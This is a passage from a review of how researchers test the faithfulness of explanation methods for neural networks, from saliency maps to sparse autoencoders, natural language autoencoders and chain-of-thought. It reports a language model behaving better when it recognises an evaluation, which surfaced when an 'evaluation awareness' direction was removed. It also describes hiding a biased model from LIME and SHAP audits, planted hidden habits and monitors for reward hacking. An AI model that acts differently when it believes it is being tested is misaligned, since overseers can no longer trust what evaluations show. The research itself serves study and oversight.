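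Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so lost information explains only about 13 of the 76 percentage points the original network lost.

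Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that had the highest attribution scores, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy meant a better attribution method. They tested 18 variants of attribution on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking of pixels or a simple edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

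These 2018 results are weaker evidence against attribution methods than they appear, because retraining changes the model under test. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model is $f = x_1$. A faithful attribution ranks $x_1$ first. After $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model learns to use $x_2$, accuracy stays the same, and ROAR gives the faithful attribution no credit. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem with redundant features and proposed removing pixels at several levels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy would show when the last copy was gone. Even then, ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels held, which can differ from how the original network used them.

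Later work found that a map's shape, such as its smoothness, also affects its ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposed a new attribution method that scored slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. Song, Cha and Seo tested this more widely in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026). They blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the image again, so the blur could not add information about the model. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81.

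The reason is probably that neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information. A network retrained on pictures of birds was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when half the picture was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model. This redundancy may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

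Song and colleagues also constructed a small example in which a map with no information about the model gets a perfect score. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. A map that correctly marks the pixel a given model uses will sometimes mark the second, and removing that pixel does not reduce a retrained model's accuracy. If a map instead always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, removing the marked pixel always removes all information about the label.

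Another way to avoid testing on unfamiliar inputs is to train the original model on masked inputs from the start.

### A biased model that passes inspection

A dishonest developer can also use the difference between real and altered inputs to hide how a model makes decisions, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and the common sampling version of SHAP both query a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real records, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment. The developer trains a detector to recognise such records and builds it into the model, which then decides by race when a record looks real and by some harmless feature when it looks artificial.

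If the detector recognises 95% of the altered records, the harmless rule produces 95% of the points LIME uses to fit its linear formula, so the explanation attributes the decision to the harmless feature. In experiments with data on reoffending, credit and crime, the researchers hid models that decided real cases by race or gender alone. The attack worked less reliably against SHAP than against LIME.

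LIME's formula may still describe the model accurately on the altered records, but an auditor wants to know how the model treats real people. Comparing realistic records that differ only in race would probably expose the rule, because the detector would be unlikely to classify them as artificial. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers in several studies used other attacks to produce almost any attribution map they wanted while hardly changing the prediction.

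### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, its maps cannot help debug the trained network. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

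Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same when the weights were randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores soon fell to about zero. A person judging the maps by eye would miss this change. The outline survives partly because, with a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to nearly zero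 once the last layer was random.

Many researchers took these checks as a reason to discard Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing but a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random network will too. A good method would therefore produce similar maps for both networks. When Yona and Greenfeld instead trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

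Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method can pass these checks merely because its maps are noisy. The checks reward low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity. A method that generated random noise without using the network would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well on the checks.

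They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers pass on no information about the surface of a lake, no upper layer, trained or random, can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. In a ResNet, shortcuts copy signals past each layer, so the outputs before and after randomising one layer remained correlated, and a faithful map should not change completely.

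Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and found that Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicted the effect better than plain or integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers. This result reverses the ranking from the sanity checks. It doesn't settle which ranking is right, because several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, and covering parts of an image can also produce inputs unfamiliar to the model. But the case against using sanity checks to rank methods doesn't depend on this result, since noise gets a top score on them. The checks are more useful for rejecting a method for a particular model and task, provided that a correct map would have to change.

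### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing in advance which features determine the label. Yona and Greenfeld placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that had no effect on it. A network can do well on this task only by using the photograph that determines the label. Their network was about 77% accurate, and both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. With a random network, the two methods highlighted both photographs.

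Larger benchmarks use artificial scenes. CLEVR-XAI contains questions about rendered geometric objects and records which objects matter for each answer. FunnyBirds consists of artificial birds whose parts a researcher can remove one at a time. Removing the beak gives a complete picture of a bird without one, instead of a photograph with a grey patch where the beak was.

A model does not necessarily use the rule in its data. Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label. All 16 shared noise about ten times as strong as the signal. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining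 had failed.

But the model was a linear formula fitted to all 16 features, and such a formula generally uses the uninformative ones to suppress the shared noise. ROAR identified the features that carry information about the label, while the test without retraining identified features the fitted model used.

A planted rule shows whether an attribution is correct only if the researcher can verify that the model follows the rule. This is easiest when the model is simple enough to read, like the classifiers with at most ten features that Ribeiro and colleagues used to test LIME. A deep network's high accuracy is evidence that it learned the rule, but the network may have found a shortcut that the designer overlooked. Success on such tasks is also weak evidence that an attribution method will work on photographs in which dozens of cues overlap.

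### Disagreement between methods, and a benchmark from 2026

Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared explanations of the same predictions across six attribution methods and four tasks, and coined the term "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. Some disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. A user who wants a single explanation still has to choose a method, and the tests described so far often favour different ones.

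Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (August 2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested whether an attribution method chosen for one network also suits another. Most evidence about attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and can combine information from distant ones. The benchmark applied 13 methods to eight networks, including both types, on the same 1,000 photographs.

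One measure, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The researchers ranked the methods by this measure on each network, and the average rank correlation between networks was only 0.35. A stricter measure is the share of a map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline. The table lists the pointing-game result first and the stricter measure second. A random map would score about 0.61 on the pointing game and 0.18 on the stricter measure.

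| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was nearly perfect on the convolutional network and worse than chance on the standard transformer. The perfect scores on Swin-B look much weaker by the stricter measure, because only about half of each map's total score lay on the object.

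A map scores well on both measures if it covers the object, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map would highlight the snow and get a low score. Different methods also did best on plausibility and faithfulness in a study of cancer diagnosis from lymph node images. According to a news summary, Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists' annotations, while SHAP came first in an erasure test.

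The benchmark's main test of faithfulness did not distinguish between the methods. The test changes 224 randomly chosen pixels, adds up their scores, and records how much the output changes. It repeats this 20 times, then computes the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57).

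The settings may be part of the reason. Each change affected less than half a percent of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so it may hardly have moved the output. With 20 changes, correlations between two unrelated quantities would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The researchers measured standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.25 for single images, so the result for any one image is close to noise. They also discarded the signs of all scores beforehand, although for Integrated Gradients it was the signs that distinguished trained networks from random ones. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, which are mostly the defaults of a widely used software package, and name FunnyBirds as a next step.

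Attribution maps can also be stable without being faithful to the model. The most stable maps in the benchmark came from attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers of a transformer. These maps were nearly flat, and their highest point fell on the object about as often as it would by chance.

### Untrained networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the fish's brain because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale. It cites the saliency maps of Adebayo and colleagues, and similar results for newer methods, as plausible explanations of networks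 that had learned nothing.

The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null hypothesis. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ networks with random weights and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ measures how well the explanation fits the trained network, and $T_b$ is the same measure for random network $b$. If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, it is 2/21, or about 0.095.

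The paper's own experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. At every layer of BERT, a language model, probes told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. But they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can detect sentiment from traces of the words themselves, which survive random layers. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

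The right null hypothesis for an attribution depends on the claim being tested. The paper suggests measuring fit by the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. In a linear model, input times gradient exactly equals the effect of removing a feature, so the correlation is 1 for the trained model and for every random one. $\hat{p}$ is therefore 1, and a perfectly faithful method fails the test. Random weights are a suitable comparison for the claim that a map shows something the network learned. To test whether the scores are faithful to this network, it is better to keep the network and shuffle the scores among the features.

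*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. In the $\max$ model above, for example, $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone each account for the output. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or running further interventions that could distinguish them.

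### What a faithfulness claim has to state

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that 56% of recent explainability papers claim to include a faithfulness test. These claims are often hard to interpret because the result depends on choices that aren't visible in a single score. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, and the dead-salmon paper has a list that includes the type of claim and the alternatives that the evidence doesn't rule out. A credible claim about an attribution needs to state at least the question, the intervention, the comparison and the error.

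In the film review example, a researcher can test how much the classifier's output depends on the top-ranked word in reviews of this kind. The claim that "the explanation is faithful" is too vague to test. The researcher might replace the top-ranked word with another that fits the sentence, so that the input stays close to the classifier's training data. For comparison, the researcher would replace a random word of the same part of speech in the same way. Otherwise a method could do well merely by choosing adjectives.

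A drop of 0.50 against 0.05 in one review has no error estimate. Suppose the researcher repeats the test on 200 reviews, and the top-ranked word moves the output by 0.30 more than the random one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.018, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.33. That supports a claim about reviews in general. But if the random word had the larger effect in 24 of the 200 reviews (12%), a user who sees the explanation of a single review should know that too.

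## Tests of explanations drawn from a model's internals or its own words

Even if replacing "superb" reliably changes the film classifier's output, the experiment doesn't show why. The classifier may treat "superb" as praise, or as a word typical of critics who happen to write favourable reviews. Samek similarly objected that heat maps show the "where" but not the "what" or the "how". Many researchers have therefore turned to a network's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. Others ask language models to explain their answers in words. Both kinds of explanation are still post-hoc, so someone has to check that they match the model.

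### Concept vectors

A layer's activity on one input is a list of numbers, one per neuron, and so a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a concept, such as "striped". The best-known method of this type, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts with a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones. The researcher runs both through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activity at one layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the researcher takes a set $X$ of zebra photographs and computes

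$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x \in X : \nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}}{|X|}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's activity on photograph $x$, and $s$ is the zebra score as a function of that activity. The dot product is the rate at which the score rises when the activity moves slightly in the "striped" direction. If this rate is 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for four photographs, the TCAV score is 0.75.

A concept vector can separate the stripes on the zebra's flank from the flank's shape, while a heat map can only mark the flank. But the user has to think of the concept first, and the vector may also pick up anything else the striped pictures share, such as fabric. Random directions get TCAV scores too, so users compare $v$ with vectors made from random sets of pictures, much as the dead-salmon paper recommends. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls concept methods typically correlational,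 because they link concepts to internal activity without establishing how the network implements them.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than measuring it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for "evaluation awareness" from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Such an experiment needs a control, such as subtracting a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what a model does.

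### Heat maps for single concepts

Concept relevance propagation, from Samek's research group, splits one heat map into several. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which each neuron divides its share of the output score among the neurons that fed it. LRP combines all these shares into a single map. The newer method picks one channel (one of a convolutional layer's pattern detectors), sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and continues backwards to produce a map for that channel.

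Suppose a bird classifier gives an image a score of 10, and at some layer one channel receives 6 of that score as relevance, a second receives 3, and the rest share 1. Propagating relevance back to the pixels from the first channel alone might spread its 6 over the area around the beak, and doing the same from the second might spread its 3 over the wing. To find out what a channel represents, the researcher looks at the training images in which it received the most relevance. This helps when location is uninformative, as with the sepia photographs labelled "retro". If the images for the most relevant channel are all sepia, the classifier is probably responding to the sepia tone.

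A person still has to name the channel from those images, and the name may be wrong. The amounts depend on LRP's rules for dividing the score, so the doubts about LRP apply here too. One can check a channel by switching it off and measuring how far the score falls.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Individual neurons and channels often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for these directions without a list of concepts. It rewrites the activity $h$ as

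$$\hat h = b + \sum_{j} z_j d_j, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big].$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once. Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 features. A person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Early autoencoders had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

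Circuit analysis examines how a model's features produce its output. Researchers express the model's activity in terms of these features, use the weights between them to draw a graph from the input to the output, and then suppress features to test the graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example that also shows why labelling features is not enough. A prompt asks a model for the colour of grass. Two features in the model's middle layers, A and B, respond to the word "green", have similar example texts and promote similar output words. Suppressing B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing A changes nothing.

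The connections between features explain the difference. A leads mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while B leads to features for colour names, including one that makes the model write "green". The researchers predicted that A would matter if the question was about a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). I find this more convincing than any label, because the researchers used the graph to predict the result of an experiment before anyone had run it.

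The method worked less well on a larger set. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's output on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have changed it. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. With example texts alone the score was 0.457, hardly better than guessing. It improved to 0.381 with the connections added, and to 0.355 with the favoured output words as well. The test was small and deliberately hard, but example texts are the standard basis for labelling features, and they can make a feature look narrower than it is. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring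 text.

### Whose features are they?

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without finding the features the model uses. Suppose a model stores "animal" in the direction $(1, 0)$ and "striped" in $(0, 1)$, so that a text about a zebra gives the activity $(1, 1)$. The autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly with one unit of each direction, at a penalty of 2. It can also learn a single "zebra" direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, and use 1.41 units of it, at a penalty of 1.41. The second solution has the lower penalty, even though the model computes with two separate features.

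The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed, then paired their features as well as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a very small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. These unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some were still interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

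Retraining can't account for these differences, as it could for attributions, because here the model stays the same and only the explanation changes. A feature that passes an intervention test is still useful, but a dictionary doesn't list everything the model represents, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception may have trained an autoencoder that missed it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way of dividing up the model's activity. They also found that an older design, which uses the penalty shown above, was more stable across seeds than newer ones.

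In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activity whose true directions were known. They generated this activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

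The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. One froze the feature directions at random values, another kept them close to their random starting points, and a third froze the patterns that activate each feature at random values. The best of these came close to the fully trained autoencoders on every standard measure.

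| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence against the measures than against the autoencoders. The baseline that matched full training on interpretability let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. Within that limit, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the "random" baseline may have learned a good deal. Still, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, high scores on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has found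 the model's own features.

Steering is a more practical test. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its response to an instruction without making the response worse. Simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than autoencoder features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair because the features had been poorly chosen. When they selected and labelled the features with a better procedure, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining. However, their procedure uses labelled examples of each concept, and much of the appeal of autoencoders was that they could find concepts nobody had thought to label.

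### Models with a planted secret

Another way to test an interpretability tool against a known answer is to train a model to have a hidden habit and see whether the tool can reveal it. Researchers call such models model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result depends on how the habit is trained. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often.

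One of the tools was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. When the researchers applied it to activity from prompts unrelated to the habit, it revealed the habit in an average of 41.1% of trials with directly trained models, but in only 16.3% with models that had picked up the habit by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It was 10.8% when the researchers included the habit in a model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards.

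A likely reason is that training on a narrow set of artificial texts leaves traces, and the tools are partly detecting those. A habit that arises in ordinary training would leave no such traces. Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but the ranking of training methods changed even between two models of that size. A tool's success at finding one planted secret is therefore weak evidence that it would find a natural one.

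### From mechanisms to descriptions in words

Interpretability teams at two large laboratories have changed their priorities after results like these. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic interpretability", working on concrete safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team, which for most of its history had aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough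 to be a primary line of defence.

The main tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns one activity vector $h$ into a short text $t$, and the second tries to recover the vector from the text alone. After a supervised start on example summaries, training rewards the first copy with

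$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h(t)$ is the second copy's guess. A text that lets the second copy guess well must contain information about the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs turned up cases in which the model believed, but did not write, that someone was testing it. The researchers confirmed their case studies by independent methods. Agents equipped with NLAs also did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

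But the reward does not require the descriptions to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model that saw only an NLA's description answered questions about the original text with 79–86% accuracy. Yet 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by that text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

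Some unsupported claims may still be faithful, because a model can infer things that the text doesn't state. This is unlikely to apply to the three names. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell", which may be enough to help the second copy and so increase the reward. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

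They also found that the reward can fail to credit true information. Suppose an activity vector is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve the second copy's single best guess, because north and south average to zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second copy a noisy version of the vector to clean up. If the noisy vector points roughly north-east, the same description tells the second copy that the answer is north. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing faults and a smaller rise in false claims.

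Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims more directly by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also showed that NLAs can bring out knowledge a model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book from NLA descriptions of its own activity than from the text itself. Performance on the book periods rose early in training and then declined, so longer training didn't guarantee better descriptions.

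### Predicting what a change will do

An explanation that gives the cause of a behaviour should help someone predict what happens when the cause is removed. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline to test it on behaviour that nobody had planted. When asked to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a call in 26 of 30 attempts. When the pipeline renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

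The pipeline produced many such edits. The researchers kept those that changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and those that had seemed promising but changed it by no more than 15. A strong language model then had to predict which edits had the large effect. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model studied, and changing the predictor, the prompts and the settings didn't help.

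The tools improved some individual predictions and worsened others. Their output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. NLA descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the activity but not intervene on it, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment. The result therefore isn't evidence against interventions such as suppressing the "green" features. It also doesn't settle whether the conversation alone is enough to predict most of what anyone could predict. But the same kinds of tool had clearly helped with planted habits, which is consistent with the suspicion that planted habits are unusually easy to find.

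### What models write about themselves

The same test applies to a language model's own explanations. If Gemma had written that the names `max` and `min` misled it, a reader could have predicted the effect of renaming them. If it had written that it had worked through the arithmetic, the reader would have wrongly predicted no effect. Results so far are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mayne and colleagues that found models unreliable at stating what change to an input would alter their answer, and a 2026 paper with the same first author that found self-explanations helpful for predicting behaviour. Both findings can be right, because an explanation can improve predictions on average without identifying the exact point at which an answer changes.

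A simpler test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a cue the second time, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B only when the cue is present, the cue affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should include it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39% of the time.

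A failure on this test means that the written reasoning left out something that decided the answer. A pass covers only one cue, chosen by the experimenter, and the rest of the reasoning may still be invented. Gains on planted cues may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues point to a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted cues but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

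Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about its own decisions than an outsider does. In one test, Qwen3.5-397B explained its answers to questions that contained a cue. It identified whether the cue was responsible with an accuracy of 0.59, while Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, reached 0.64. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on records of how each of them behaves. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign that a model draws on private knowledge of itself.

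Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because a model has to write out some of its real work when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. That advantage is shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gives this as one reason for building monitors that read internal activity. The AI company Goodfire has reported some success with this approach. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), its researchers describe an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) and simple classifiers that detect it in real time.

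### Explaining a sequence of actions

Many language models now work as agents, which call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Someone investigating a failed run usually wants to know where it went wrong, and a score for each word of one output does little to show that. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore want explanations to cover the whole run, including how the agent's internal state changes. They compared attribution with a review of the log on two benchmarks, one for handling airline customers' requests and one for research tasks on the web. A language model reviewed each log without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of several rules the agent had broken, such as choosing the right tool or keeping track of the situation.

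The review of the logs could identify which error had occurred in a particular run, while SHAP and LIME could show only which kinds of error went with failure across many runs. Losing track of the situation, for instance by acting on a booking the agent had already cancelled, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs with this error were 49% less likely to succeed. The comparison between the methods is somewhat unfair, because SHAP and LIME were applied to summaries of whole runs and so could not have identified a particular step. The figures for this error are also correlations, and difficult requests may cause both the error and the failure. The language model that marks the errors can also make mistakes.

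An agent's log records what it did and the reasons it wrote down, and those reasons are open to the same doubts as any other self-explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest comparing each stated intention with the action that followed, and replaying runs under fixed conditions. An investigator can also change a step during a replay to test its effect. Suppose an agent notes the wrong travel date at step 3 and books the wrong flight at step 9. The investigator can restart the run from step 3 twenty times with the wrong date and twenty times with the right one. If the agent books the right flight in 2 of the runs with the wrong date and 17 of the runs with the right date, the wrong date was the main cause of the error. If it books the right flight in only 4 of the runs with the right date, the investigator has to look for another main cause.

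## Experiments with models that are interpretable by design

A post-hoc explanation, whether a heat map, a feature label or a model's own account in words, has to be checked against the model, and the available checks often disagree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019) proposed avoiding this problem by using models people can read wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, medicine or credit. The proposal works only if readable models predict well enough and their parts mean what people take them to mean.

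### The case against explaining black boxes

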